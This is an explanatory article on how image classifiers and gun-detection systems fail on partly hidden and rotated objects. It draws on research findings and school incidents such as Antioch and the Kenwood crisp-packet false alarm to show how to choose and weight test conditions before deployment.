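# How image classifiers fail on partly hidden and rotated objects, and how to test for it before deployment

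## What partial occlusion and unusual poses do to an image classifier

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "bus", "umbrella" or "handgun". Modern classifiers are neural networks, and on some standard collections of photographs they match or beat people. Their accuracy drops when something covers part of the object (partial occlusion) or when the object is turned to an angle from which people seldom photograph it. Both conditions are common in front of security cameras and cars. Some schools run camera software to detect guns, and a gun in use is partly covered by a hand. Cars carry software to detect pedestrians, who sometimes step out from behind parked vans. Anyone deciding whether such a system is fit for use needs to know its accuracy under these conditions, which the usual test score barely measures.

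### Forms of occlusion and pose

Occlusion can be solid, as when a door frame or a rucksack covers one block of the object, or scattered, as when leaves, fence wire or falling snow break the object into fragments. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) use the term diffuse occlusion for objects seen through holes in a fence or foliage. The distinction matters for testing because the two kinds can reduce accuracy by different amounts. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports tests of CLIP, a type of vision-language model that can label an image from a written prompt. One CLIP model correctly classified 81.0% of uncovered vehicles. Across increasing levels of occlusion, it kept an average of 60 to 62% of that accuracy under simulated snow and rain, and 77 to 81% under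 blacked-out panels, bars and grid cells. Smaller and larger models showed the same gap, though the researchers ran each test only once.

A hand holding an object also tends to cover the same part of it every time, such as the grip of a pistol or the handle of a knife. In self-occlusion, the near side of an object hides its far side. No single camera can avoid this, so testers usually treat it as a matter of pose.

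The occlusion level is the share of the object that is hidden. Kassaw and colleagues grade it in three steps (nothing hidden, up to half, more than half). Some other studies report the share of the whole image that the occluder covers. That figure also counts covered background, so it can be smaller or larger than the occlusion level. For example, if foliage covers half the image but none of the object, the figure is 50% while the occlusion level is zero.

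Pose is an object's orientation relative to the camera. Three angles describe it: yaw (a turn left or right), pitch (front end up or down) and roll (a tilt to one side). For recognition, it is more useful to distinguish in-plane rotation from rotation in depth. An in-plane rotation turns the object about the camera's line of sight and keeps the same surfaces in view, so turning the photograph can imitate it. A rotation in depth turns the object about some other axis, which hides some surfaces, reveals others and changes the object's proportions in the picture.

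That change of proportions is called foreshortening. Ignoring perspective, a length $L$ at an angle $\theta$ to the image plane appears as $L\cos\theta$ in the picture. Seen from the side, a 20 cm pistol has the familiar outline of a barrel at right angles to a grip. Turned 60 degrees towards the camera, it looks 10 cm long, and at 80 degrees about 3.5 cm. Pointed straight at the camera, it looks like a small upright block with a hole near the top. The side of a 12-metre bus at 80 degrees looks about 2 metres long, less than the width of its front, and the row of windows becomes very narrow.

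An object's canonical pose is the view from which people usually photograph it. For a bus, this is a view from the side or a front corner, at about eye level.

### What a score from a random split measures

To build a classifier, engineers collect images, have people label them, and divide the collection at random into a training set and a test set. The network turns each training image into one number per label. After every batch of images, the training program adjusts the network's weights so that the number for the correct label goes up relative to the others. After training, the engineers run the network on the test set and measure its accuracy, which is the share of images for which the correct label gets the highest number.

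Because images are split at random, the test set contains roughly the same mixture of conditions as the training set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A test on such data, called an in-distribution test, gives a fair estimate of accuracy on more images from the same source. However, it will include hardly any occluded objects if the source has hardly any.

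ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, contains few images marked as partly hidden. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare each of its 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same class and mark what differed. The annotators marked 219 images as blocked by another object and 105 as blocked by a person, which includes hands holding the object. That is at most 324 images, or 0.65%, fewer than one for every three classes. In a random sample of 12,000 training images, annotators used the two marks 103 times, or 0.86%. The real numbers are probably somewhat higher, because only one annotator judged each image and a hand would not be marked if the typical images also showed one. Still, getting all 324 wrong would lower a network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

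The arithmetic behind this is simple and worth having to hand. Divide a test set into slices, each made up of the images that share one condition, so that every image falls into exactly one slice. Let $w_k$ be slice $k$'s share of the images and $A_k$ the accuracy on it. Overall accuracy is then the weighted sum

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of clear views and 50% of occluded ones. If 2% of the test images are occluded, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 50, or 96.1%. Over a crowded doorway where 40% of the objects are occluded, the same classifier's overall accuracy is 0.60 × 97 + 0.40 × 50, or 78.2%. The first test also reveals little about accuracy on occluded images, because the overall figure would stay between 95.1% and 97.1% whether the classifier got all of them wrong or all of them right. Two products one point apart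 on that test could be fifty points apart on occluded objects.

A tester needs the classifier's accuracy on each slice of the test data and the share of images at the deployment site that fall into each slice. Those shares can vary even between neighbouring cameras. *Attribute Descent* (2022) reports very different viewpoint patterns for different cameras in datasets used to re-identify people and vehicles, because the cameras are fixed and people and cars follow set lanes past them.

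Idrissi and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a common type of network, with 84% overall accuracy on ImageNet. Images that differed from typical ones mainly by occlusion were about twice as common among its mistakes as in the whole set, which implies that it misclassified roughly a third of them, compared with 16% of all images. The sample was small, though. Occlusion by an object was the main difference in only 80 images, and occlusion by a person in 60.

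### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An out-of-distribution test uses the same classes of object as the training set but under conditions that were rare or absent there, such as when objects are partly covered or rotated. Out-of-distribution detection is a separate task, done while the system is running. A program checks each incoming image and flags those that look unfamiliar, so that the system can leave them unlabeled or pass them to a person.

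*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) uses a driving example to distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. If a model trained on sunny roads is given an image of a car in the snow, the shift is covariate, and the model should still answer "car". If it is given an image of a deer, which is not on its list of labels, the shift is semantic, and the model should reject the image rather than label it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, where $X$ is the image and $Y$ is the label. This means that the distribution of images changes while the correct label for any given image stays the same.

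Unusual poses and moderate occlusion fit that definition well, but heavy occlusion fits it less clearly. If only two centimetres of dark metal show above a pocket, the picture may equally well show a pistol or a phone, and no label is certain to be correct.

A run-time flag for unfamiliar images cannot replace a test. A half-hidden gun is a known object in a rare condition, and the classifier should name it. If the system flags the image as unfamiliar and then drops it, the system has missed a dangerous object. There is some reason to expect this. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the leading detection methods of the time relied largely on changes in appearance, and they performed significantly worse when the test included known classes under changed conditions. A vendor who answers a question about occlusion by describing an out-of-distribution detector has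 not shown that the classifier can recognize partly hidden objects.

### Why accuracy falls

Some loss of accuracy under occlusion is unavoidable. Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an optimal model might lose accuracy as more of the object is hidden, because the image contains less information about it. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't by itself prove that a classifier is defective.

Covering an object hides part of it and also adds something to the image. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) separated these effects using photographs of 196 kinds of car. They generated irregular masks and filled them with either flat grey or cut-outs of vegetation, rubble or smoke. The filling doesn't change how much of the car is hidden, so any difference in accuracy between fillings comes from the covering material. For a network trained only on uncovered cars, vegetation and rubble lowered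 accuracy more than smoke or grey did. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network were consistent with this result. Under grey masks the influence stayed on the visible parts of the car, while under vegetation and rubble it often moved to the covering. The accuracy measurements show that the occluder's texture does harm of its own. The explanation that its features mix with those of the object rests on example maps, which are weaker evidence.

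The leading explanation for failures on unusual poses is that training photographs cluster around the usual views. This clustering is well documented. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) noted that photographers favour canonical viewpoints. The best measurement comes from *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026), which worked out the orientation of the object in 22.8 million frames from 114,000 videos in which people had filmed everyday objects from many sides. It plotted the directions from which the cameras viewed the objects, both for these frames and for older collections. In ImageNet3D, a set of about 86,000 photographs with orientation labels, the directions concentrate sharply around the object's equator, the band from which people normally take pictures. The video frames cover nearly the whole sphere, with slightly more views from the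 front and a little above.

Sommer and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on each collection and tested it on the others. The task was to estimate an object's orientation to within 30 degrees. Trained on ImageNet3D, the model succeeded on 58.6% of ImageNet3D's own test images and 10.2% of the images from the videos. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because some objects, such as bottles, have no single correct yaw. When every equivalent orientation is accepted, the figures are 64.2% and 28.0%. The drop is still steep, and the researchers attribute it to viewpoint bias. However, estimating an orientation is a different task from naming an object, and the two collections also differ in their categories and kinds of image.

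*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D models, describes object classifiers as strongly overfit to standard views. It cites a 2019 experiment by Alcorn and colleagues in which unusual poses caused frequent errors. Networks did comparatively well on the ImageNet-X images marked for pose, but this is weak evidence that they can handle a pose as unusual as a bus on its side. Annotators marked 39,862 of the 50,000 images for pose, some for differences as mild as an animal facing left or sitting elsewhere in the frame.

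None of this shows that narrow coverage causes the errors. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested that directly in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. They excluded some combinations of object class and viewpoint from training, then trained networks on more and more of the remaining combinations while holding the total number of images constant. As coverage increased, performance on the excluded combinations rose substantially. Performance on new images from the familiar combinations fell, so an in-distribution test would have favoured the narrower training set. The score combined accuracy at naming the object with accuracy at naming the viewpoint, and the two did not always rise together. The datasets were also small; one had six classes of toy vehicle on a turntable, and another had five car models in 15,000 rendered images. It is reasonable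 to extrapolate that coverage matters as much for a network trained on hundreds of millions of photographs, but these experiments did not test that.

The kind of rotation also matters. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 aeroplanes. The networks saw some objects at every orientation during training and the rest only within a narrow range. When the researchers tested the restricted objects at new orientations, the networks performed best on small turns and on in-plane rotations of the familiar views. Training with more objects shown at every orientation helped, but mainly for in-plane rotations. In-plane rotation can still cause errors in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, which don't show objects at every orientation. *Are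 we done with object recognition?* (2017) describes a network that failed at regular intervals as a person turned an object in front of a robot's camera, with the same face always visible. The failures came at angles less common in ImageNet.

Classifiers may fail on objects rotated in depth because the rotation changes the outline, as when a pistol seen end-on no longer has the shape of a pistol. The change in outline is certain, but the claim that it causes the failures is conjecture. Cooper and colleagues included a term for similar silhouettes in their formula for predicting the orientations at which a network would recognise an object. The term helped in special cases, such as an aeroplane known from the front and then shown from behind, but otherwise added little. End-on views are also rare in photographs, so rarity alone could produce the same errors. Training a classifier on many end-on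 views, then checking whether it still confused them, would help separate the two explanations.

### From classifiers to detectors

Most camera monitoring uses an object detector, a model that both locates objects in an image and labels them. Nearly all the experiments above tested models on objects that had already been located. Kassaw and colleagues, for example, cropped each object from its video frame using a box that people had drawn, plus a small margin. A detector has to locate the object itself, and occlusion can make it miss. The chance that it reports an object correctly is the chance of locating it times the chance of labelling it correctly once located. If occlusion reduces the chance of locating an object to 80% and the chance of then labelling it correctly to 75%, the detector correctly reports 60% of the objects, but a classifier test would measure only the 75% labelling accuracy.

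Detectors also report an object only when their confidence passes a threshold, so occlusion can cause a miss by lowering the confidence, even if "handgun" is still the highest-scoring label. But a detector on a video feed gets many frames, and the hand may have moved in one of them, so classifier accuracy is not a strict upper limit on detector performance. The experiments are most useful for choosing which conditions to include in a detector's test. Measuring the detector's performance requires running it, especially to measure false alarms, which are reports of a dangerous object when none is present. A classifier test in which every image contains an object from the list cannot measure how often a detector will report a gun in an empty corridor.

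## Choosing test conditions from how the system will be used

No test can include every view of every object, so a tester starts by working out what the cameras at the site will record. School gun detection is a good example because several of its failures are public. Companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that runs an object detector on video from a school's existing security cameras. When the software reports a gun, it sends an image to people who decide whether to call the police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) reports that four of the state's 24 school districts use such software.

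### Antioch: was the gun in view?

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds from a 9 mm pistol in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. He killed one student and wounded at least one other before shooting himself. The school was running Omnilert's software, which raised no alert on his gun.

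The school district's spokesman, Sean Braisted, attributed this to the shooter's position and location relative to the cameras, and district officials said the shooter was too far away, according to Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*.

Omnilert says the gun was never in view. Its chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo (*School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*) that the software had not failed to recognise the weapon. The company later told WPLN News, a Nashville public radio newsroom, that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. As far as Omnilert knew, the shooter had kept the gun hidden until he reached the cafeteria.

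Antonyous Henin, a student who was shot in the arm, has sued Omnilert. More than a year after the shooting, his lawyer, Bishoy Fam, told WPLN News that the case shows how badly AI can fail. He also accused the company of "broken promises" and of changing the marketing on its website afterwards. Omnilert had not yet answered the suit in court. Fam's complaint about marketing doesn't depend on whether the gun was in view, because in either case a school could have misunderstood what the product covered when buying it.

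These accounts overlap, but they don't all describe the same failure. In a coverage failure, the object never comes into the view of a monitored camera, for example because the camera points at the wrong part of the room. In a recognition failure, the object is visible but the software doesn't recognise it. "Too far away" is harder to classify, because a distant gun may still appear in the picture, but very small. If a person looking at the frame could have made it out, that would be a recognition failure, even if the remedy were a longer lens and not a better model. It isn't clear from the public statements which kind of failure occurred at Antioch, so it is not a proven case of software failing to recognise a gun.

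Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera produced an alert when police officers arrived with their guns drawn. That is good evidence that the software was running and could recognise some guns in that view, but it doesn't show where the shooter's gun was. Recorded video would be better evidence of that. An Omnilert spokesman told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of any that were running detection. If a camera that wasn't running detection recorded the gun, testing the software on that recording would show whether wider coverage would have produced an alert. The district has since added the software to more cameras, and Omnilert now recommends enabling it on every eligible one, which improves coverage but not the software's ability to recognise guns.

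A buyer needs both. If $c$ is the chance that a gun comes into a monitored view during an incident, and $r$ is the chance that the software recognises it once it does, then

$$P(\text{alert}) = c \times r.$$

Suppose $c$ is 40% and $r$ is 90%. The system then raises an alert in 36% of incidents. Raising $r$ to 99% brings that to just under 40%, while doubling $c$ brings it to 72%. No test of the model measures $c$. The share of cameras with the software doesn't measure it either, because a well-chosen quarter of the cameras might cover most of the places where people gather. Schools have a reason to leave some cameras out, because the software costs $100 to $300 per camera per year. The Maryland Center for School Safety, which reported those prices, found that districts usually equip only some of a school's cameras.

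Measuring coverage is easy. One person walks the site holding a bright card at hip height, and another marks on a floor plan where the card appears in a monitored view. They should do this during a normal day, because a crowd or an open door can block a view that is clear when the building is empty.

The 17 seconds also matter because the emergency response at Antioch could have started after the last shot. Fraser told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in under a second and that, in most cases, a response starts less than 20 seconds after detection. Musa also suggests that the gun may have been out too briefly to trigger an alert. Test conditions should therefore include how long the object stays in view, and the tester should record the delay as well as whether an alert came.

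### Kenwood: a crisp packet in the hand

Nine months later, the same company's software produced a false alarm in Baltimore County, Maryland. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice and had a packet of Doritos. The software reported a possible gun, and armed police later handcuffed and searched him.

Accounts of the image differ, and Omnilert declined to release it, citing its privacy policy. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it. He added that most people would take it for a gun even after being told it wasn't one. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips.

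Accounts of Allen's grip also differ. In a report the following month, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education described an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at a slight angle, near the hip or pocket, according to the Baltimore Banner. Allen described his grip as "two hands and one finger out" in Hindustan Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens*. These accounts may describe different moments, and a tester can stage both grips.

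The inspector general concluded that the movement, position and angle of the student's hand triggered the alert, not the crisp packet itself. If so, testing the system with a packet lying on a table would not reveal the problem. But it is difficult to know why a neural network produced a particular output, and The Baltimore Banner mentions no experiment behind the conclusion. An easy experiment would be to have a volunteer stand in the same spot under the same light and repeat the same hand position with a crisp packet, then a phone, then nothing. If the alerts continued with an empty hand, that would support the inspector general's conclusion.

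The time of day also helps determine which conditions to test. The alert came at 7:04 p.m., more than half an hour after sunset in Baltimore in late October. Omnilert partly blames the lighting, which a test confined to school hours would have left out.

The human reviewers disagreed. Omnilert's team first judged that the image showed a gun and passed it on. The district's safety staff cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, and police arrived at 7:23. The principal told the inspector general's investigators that she hadn't noticed the cancellation until she had watched the video and spoken to the police. The investigators found that a person who opened the image on a phone and zoomed in on the hand could miss the text message cancelling the alert.

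A test of this system should therefore also cover how people handle its alerts. The tester can trigger an alert, have the safety office cancel it, and then ask every recipient what they think its status is. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them from the police department, so there were many chances for someone to have outdated information.

On 17 November 2026 Allen and the three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several others. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, they allege unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence, and they want a court to stop the district from using the system until it improves its training and procedures. They say the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that the three officials who cancelled it recognised the object as a crisp packet. If the 90% figure is right, only a threshold above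 90% would have blocked this alert, which would probably also block many correct alerts for half-hidden guns.

The students' account of the principal's role also differs from hers. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* describes their claim that she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on any of this. Omnilert replied that it builds the system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also said that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled.

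### The clarinet

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown after ZeroEyes software identified a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes analysts check each image before the company notifies a school or the police. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed.

Less is known about this image than about the one at Kenwood. Jacobs doesn't describe how the student held the clarinet or what the analysts saw. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests the student held it like a rifle, but she may only have been giving general advice. If the student was aiming the clarinet, the error involves an unusual act, and a human reviewer might reasonably make it too. If the student was just carrying it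 to a music lesson, the error could happen on any school day, so this condition matters more, though both belong in the test.

### Athena: distance and angle together

*A.I. security cameras are the latest high-tech attempt to combat mass shooters* (Warner, 2019) reports that Athena Security, a start-up in Texas, found one weak spot when it tested its own gun detection software in 2019. The software missed a handgun or assault rifle when the person holding it stood 30 feet (about 9 metres) away and pointed it straight at the camera. The detection rate was 100% in every other scenario the company tried, including guns turned to the left or right, people moving with the gun, and guns at any angle within 25 feet.

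According to that account, neither the distance nor the angle alone was enough to cause a miss. The system detected an end-on gun at 25 feet but missed one that was end-on and farther away. A tester who started from an easy view and varied one condition at a time would not have found the problem.

The result is weak evidence about any product on sale now because it is seven years old and comes from the vendor, and Warner does not give the number of trials or any details of the camera. An object looks only a sixth smaller at 30 feet than at 25, which is a small change for a system to go from perfect to failing. The model may have been close to its limit at 25 feet, or there may have been too few trials to find the misses at that distance. Still, the result is a good reason to put the combination on the list.

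The geometry is easy to work out for any camera. For an object near the middle of the picture, the number of pixels across it is roughly

$$n = \frac{sW}{2d\tan(\varphi/2)},$$

where $s$ is the object's apparent length, $W$ the width of the picture in pixels, $d$ the distance and $\varphi$ the camera's horizontal angle of view. Take a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree angle of view. A 20 cm pistol seen from the side is 64 pixels long at 3 metres, 21 at 9 metres and 13 at 15 metres. Foreshortening reduces $s$, and so $n$, still further. Many detectors also shrink each frame before processing it. At a third of the original width, those 21 pixels become 7, so it is worth asking the vendor what size of image the model actually receives. Evaluators at a US government laboratory had concerns in 2023 about how ZeroEyes software would work with anything but high-quality images, as Gizmodo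 noted.

Camera height also changes the angle. If the camera is 3 metres up and a gun is held 1.2 metres above the floor, the line of sight slopes down at 11 degrees when the person is 9 metres away horizontally, and at 42 degrees when they are 2 metres away. The pitch therefore changes as the person walks towards the camera, and the closest view, which has the most pixels on the gun, is the least like an ordinary photograph.

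### Writing the list

The list below shows test conditions drawn from the incidents and the geometry. The values are examples, and a tester would replace them with measurements from the site.

| Condition | Where to find the range | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Nearest and farthest places where a person can stand in each view | 2, 5, 9 and 15 m |
| Camera height | Installation records | 2.5 and 4 m |
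| Object angle | Directions in which people walk and turn | Side-on, diagonal, end-on |
| Share of the object hidden | Ways of holding and carrying it | None, up to half, more than half |
| Cause of hiding | Recorded video of clothing, furniture and crowds | Hand, sleeve, bag, table edge, passer-by |
| Lighting | Recorded video from a full day and evening | Daylight, window glare, ceiling lights, outdoor lamps after dark |
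| Harmless look-alikes | Past alerts, and what students carry | Phone, umbrella, crisp packet, clarinet |

How much of the object is hidden and what hides it need separate rows because, as the experiments on vegetation and rubble showed, the covering material can itself reduce accuracy. Look-alikes also need to be tested under the other six conditions, because a phone held at the hip after dark is a different test from a phone held to the ear at noon.

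Past alerts are probably the best source of look-alikes, and a district that already runs such a system will have plenty. Baltimore County has had thousands since 2023, and according to the inspector general, fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. (The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* gives this as a 99% false-positive rate, which goes slightly further than the inspector general's figure, because an alert on a police officer's own pistol would be correct but need no call.) A school without past alerts can start with the objects that vendors claim their systems can tell from guns. Omnilert has listed phones, hand tools and common office objects, but not musical instruments.

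For a gun, the first six rows allow 1,056 combinations, counting "nothing hidden" once because it has no cause, which is far too many to stage. Testing each value once, from an easy starting view, needs fewer than twenty set-ups but would have missed Athena's weakness. A sensible compromise is pairwise testing, a method from software engineering in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. This list needs only a few dozen well-chosen set-ups. At least one would put an end-on gun at 9 metres, even if nobody had thought to test that combination. Pairwise testing can still miss failures that need three conditions at once.

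### Rare poses and serious ones

Someone paying for the test may object that a gun pointing at the camera, or a gun upside down, is too rare to be worth the time. The objection has some merit, because staging takes hours of people's work and each set-up used for a rare view leaves one fewer for the most common views.

A pose that is rare in photographs may be the usual one for a particular camera. A camera above an entrance faces the people walking in, so anything they hold pointing forwards, including a gun, points roughly at the camera. The relevant measure here is the share of gun incidents in which the pose occurs in a monitored view.

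Frequency also has to be weighed against harm. Let $f_k$ be the share of incidents that fall under condition $k$, $m_k$ the miss rate there, and $h_k$ the harm that a prompt alert would have averted. The expected harm from misses, per incident, is

$$H = \sum_k f_k\, m_k\, h_k.$$

The definition of $h_k$ needs care, because an alert averts only part of the harm of a shooting. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that people who plan a shooting usually take the gun out very shortly before using it, which leaves almost no time to intervene. If he is right, $h_k$ is small. Braisted was thinking of incidents in which an armed person comes from outside or walks the halls with the gun in hand. In those, $h_k$ is larger because an alert may leave time to lock doors. They disagree partly about which kind of incident to expect, so a school can put both kinds in the table and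 see how much the difference matters.

All the numbers in the table below are invented. They are for 1,000 incidents in which a gun comes into a monitored view, and the harm averted by an alert in the first row counts as 1.

| Condition | Incidents | Harm an alert averts | Miss rate | Misses | Harm from misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried in a corridor, side-on | 750 | 1 | 4% | 30 | 30 |
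| Carried in a corridor, more than half hidden | 200 | 1 | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| Carried towards an entrance, end-on | 40 | 5 | 80% | 32 | 160 |
| Held upside down | 10 | 1 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 131 | 259 |

The end-on view makes up 4% of the incidents, about a quarter of the misses and 62% of the harm. Much of that harm figure comes from the weight of 5, which someone could fairly dispute. With a weight of 1, the end-on view would contribute 32 of 131 units, still slightly more than the side-on view, which accounts for three quarters of the incidents. The objection does hold for the upside-down gun, because even if the software missed all ten, the harm would come to 10 units.

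The miss rates are unknown before the test, but the tester can multiply incidents by harm to get the most harm each condition could contribute if the software missed every gun. Here those maximums are 750, 200, 200 and 10. Test time should go to conditions with a high maximum and an uncertain miss rate. The upside-down gun can have a handful of trials or none. The side-on view has the highest maximum, but a vendor is also most likely to have good evidence for it already.

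The shares are the least certain numbers in the calculation, because few schools have ever had a gun incident on camera. It therefore helps to try several values. If the end-on share is 2% and an alert averts only twice as much harm there, the row still contributes 32 units, about the same as the side-on view. If a condition stays near the top under every plausible guess, the tester can include it without knowing the true share.

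The same weighing applies to look-alikes, based on how often people hold the object that way, how often the software reports it, how often reviewers let the report through, and what happens next. A phone in the hand is extremely common, but a reviewer can usually dismiss it in seconds. A clarinet is rare in most corridors but routine outside a music room, and a false alarm over one put all of Lawton Chiles school into lockdown. Omnilert's statement that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome reflects a choice to give missed guns more weight than false alarms, which leaves reviewers to deal with the false alarms.

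A school can choose differently, but either choice has a drawback. After a student with a knife got past the walk-through scanners at a school in Utica, New York, the district raised the scanners' sensitivity. The rate of false alarms doubled, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the manufacturer. Writing down the weight of each error before the test gives a school a basis for choosing the setting. If it waits until after an incident, it will probably give too much weight to the error it has just suffered.

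## Testing with artificially hidden parts

A tester can learn a good deal from existing photographs before staging anything at the site. A short program covers part of the object in each photograph, runs the classifier again and checks whether the label is still right. Repeating this with larger patches gives a curve of accuracy against the share of the object hidden. The work is quick, and any change in the label must be due to the patch because nothing else in the picture changes.

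### Making the covered images

The starting set should consist of clear photographs with labels that a person has checked. It is better to keep every photograph, even those the classifier gets wrong with nothing covered, and to plot the clean accuracy (the accuracy with nothing hidden) as the first point on the curve. Discarding the misclassified photographs would make the curve start at 100%, which conceals the clean accuracy, and would give competing classifiers different test sets.

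Patches can differ in size, shape, fill and position, and a test with only one kind can mislead. Plain boxes are the easiest to make, but they often make the test too easy. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) covered pictures of vehicles with white boxes, boxes of random noise, textured boxes and cut-outs of real objects. They tested VGG-16, an older network that they had fine-tuned only on uncovered vehicles, and it classified 99.2% of uncovered vehicles correctly. With 40 to 60% of the vehicle hidden, it scored 92.0% under white boxes but 79.6% under the cut-outs.

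Steps of 10 percentage points are usually enough to show where accuracy starts to fall. The program should save its masks so that every classifier gets the same covered images. It should also draw several random masks per photograph, because a single mask may miss the important part.

One control is to cover an equal area of background without covering the object. If accuracy falls almost as much, the classifier is reacting to the patch rather than the loss of the object. A second control is to cover the object completely. With 20 equally common classes, accuracy should then drop to about 5%. Higher accuracy means that the classifier is using the surroundings, such as a hand or a road. A patch that follows the object's outline would undermine this test, because an object such as a pistol is still recognizable from its silhouette.

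It also helps to record which wrong labels the classifier gives. Tousi (2025), in *Evaluating Model to Human Alignment Image Occlusion*, found that under occlusion most models trained on images alone shifted towards predicting particular categories regardless of the picture. If a classifier nearly always labels half-covered pistols "phone", it has a more specific fault than an accuracy figure can show, and probably one that is easier to fix.

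The same images can be used to test an object detector. The tester counts an object as found if the detector reports it in the right place, with the right label, and with confidence above the threshold used at the site. A detector test also needs patches over empty hands and phones, because a dark rectangle in someone's hand may itself trigger a false alarm.

### Share of the image and share of the object

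The horizontal axis of the curve can show either the share $m$ of the image that the patch covers or the share $h$ of the object that it hides. If the object fills a share $f$ of the image, $h$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{m+f-1}{f}\right) \le h \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{m}{f}\right).$$

For a car that fills 80% of a cropped picture, a patch over 30% of the image hides between 12.5% and 37.5% of the car. For a pistol that fills 2% of a camera frame, the same patch can hide anywhere from none to all of the pistol. Fine, scattered masks are more predictable. Simulated snow spread evenly over 30% of the image hides close to 30% of any object much larger than a flake.

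A large patch placed at random in a camera frame will usually either miss the pistol or cover it completely, so accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as the patch grows. This happens whether the classifier copes well with half-hidden pistols or can't recognise them at all, because the curve mostly measures how often the patch lands on the pistol. If accuracy were plotted against the share of the pistol hidden, the curves for these two classifiers would look quite different.

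Measuring the share of the object that is hidden takes more work, because somebody has to outline each object. Kortylewski and colleagues used outlines from existing datasets and graded their images in bands of 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% of the object hidden. Other studies use different bands. *Beyond the Visible* (2025), which introduced a set of 1,365 images for testing vision-language models on occlusion, counts everything from 40% upwards as heavy. Gijzen and colleagues report the share of the image instead. A vendor's claim of "92% accuracy under heavy occlusion" means very little unless the vendor says which share it measured and where "heavy" begins.

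### Random and worst-case positions

A tester who puts the patch at random positions is estimating how often the label survives. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses the term average-case robustness for this probability. That work deals with random noise, but the idea carries over to patches. It contrasts the average case with adversarial robustness, where all that matters is whether the probability falls short of one. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) states the strict requirement formally. If $\mathscr{P}(x)$ is the set of all covered versions of an image $x$, the classifier $f$ is robust on $x$ only if

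$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathscr{P}(x).$$

Suppose a patch has 1,000 possible positions on a picture of a pistol and the classifier fails at ten of them. Its average-case robustness is 99%, but it fails the strict requirement. A test of 100 random positions would miss all ten more than a third of the time. Random placement can therefore estimate a failure rate, but it is a poor way to find out whether a failing position exists.

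Finding the worst position for a mask takes a search. In a 2023 MIT master's thesis, *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu tried two search methods and found that hiding fewer than 10% of an image's pixels was enough to fool classifiers. Because that percentage is of the whole image, a mask of that size could completely cover a small object. Still, hiding the same share at random positions would usually cause far fewer errors.

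A more rigorous approach is to prove that no position causes a failure. *OccRob* (2023) describes a method for this that allows for positions between whole pixels. Such a proof holds only for the occluders it covers. According to *Some Complexity Results*, the calculation is easier if all hidden pixels must have the same value, but a proof for plain grey squares would not apply to a striped sleeve.

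For a school, randomly placed masks are a fair model of passers-by and furniture, which hide parts of an object by chance. A person concealing a gun chooses what to cover, but can't see the classifier's output and will use a sleeve or a bag, not a pattern of pixels that took a computer thousands of attempts to find. Testing the worst case over all possible masks is therefore stricter than a school needs.

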